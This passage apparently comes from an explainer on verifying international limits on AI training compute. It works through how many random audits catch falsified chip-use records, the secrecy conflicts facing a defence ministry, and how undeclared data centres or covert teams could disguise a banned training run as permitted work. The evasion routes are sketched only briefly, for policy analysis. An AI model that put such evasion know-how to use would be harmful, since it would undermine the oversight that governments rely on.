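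If 4% of the records were false and monitors could recognise a false one whenever they reran it, $n$ random checks would find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.96^n$$

With 75 checks, the chance of detection is about 95%. If each check repeated an hour's work on eight chips, all 75 would use only 600 chip-hours. Detecting a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, would be much harder because the false records would make up 0.04% of the total. Monitors would need about 7,500 checks for the same chance of detection.

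A defence ministry would object that the computing jobs sampled for inspection contain intelligence reports. Trusted computers could check the jobs inside the base and send out only a yes or a no, but both governments would have to be sure that the equipment had no hidden transmitter and could not be made to give a false answer. Until engineers can build such equipment, the ministry would have to show inspectors some secret work, switch the chips off, or ask its rival to rely on cables, cameras and whistleblowers.

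Even if the records left out all contents, a sudden rise in chip use might show that the armed forces were preparing an operation. The ministry could guard against this by releasing its figures three months late. But a rival would want daily figures, because 2,000 chips could complete a banned run in about two weeks if the ministry secretly replaced the slow cables. The two might compromise on an automatic alarm that reported only suspicious activity, though the rival would demand to look inside after every false alarm.

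None of these checks would cover chips that the ministry had not declared, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A covert team could test new methods on a few hidden chips, then use those methods in a larger run at the declared site, disguised as permitted work. Scher proposes reviewing all training code at declared sites for relevant methods that are not already known. AI systems could do most of the reading and report only violations, but the ministry would have to let software trusted by its rival read some of its most secret code.
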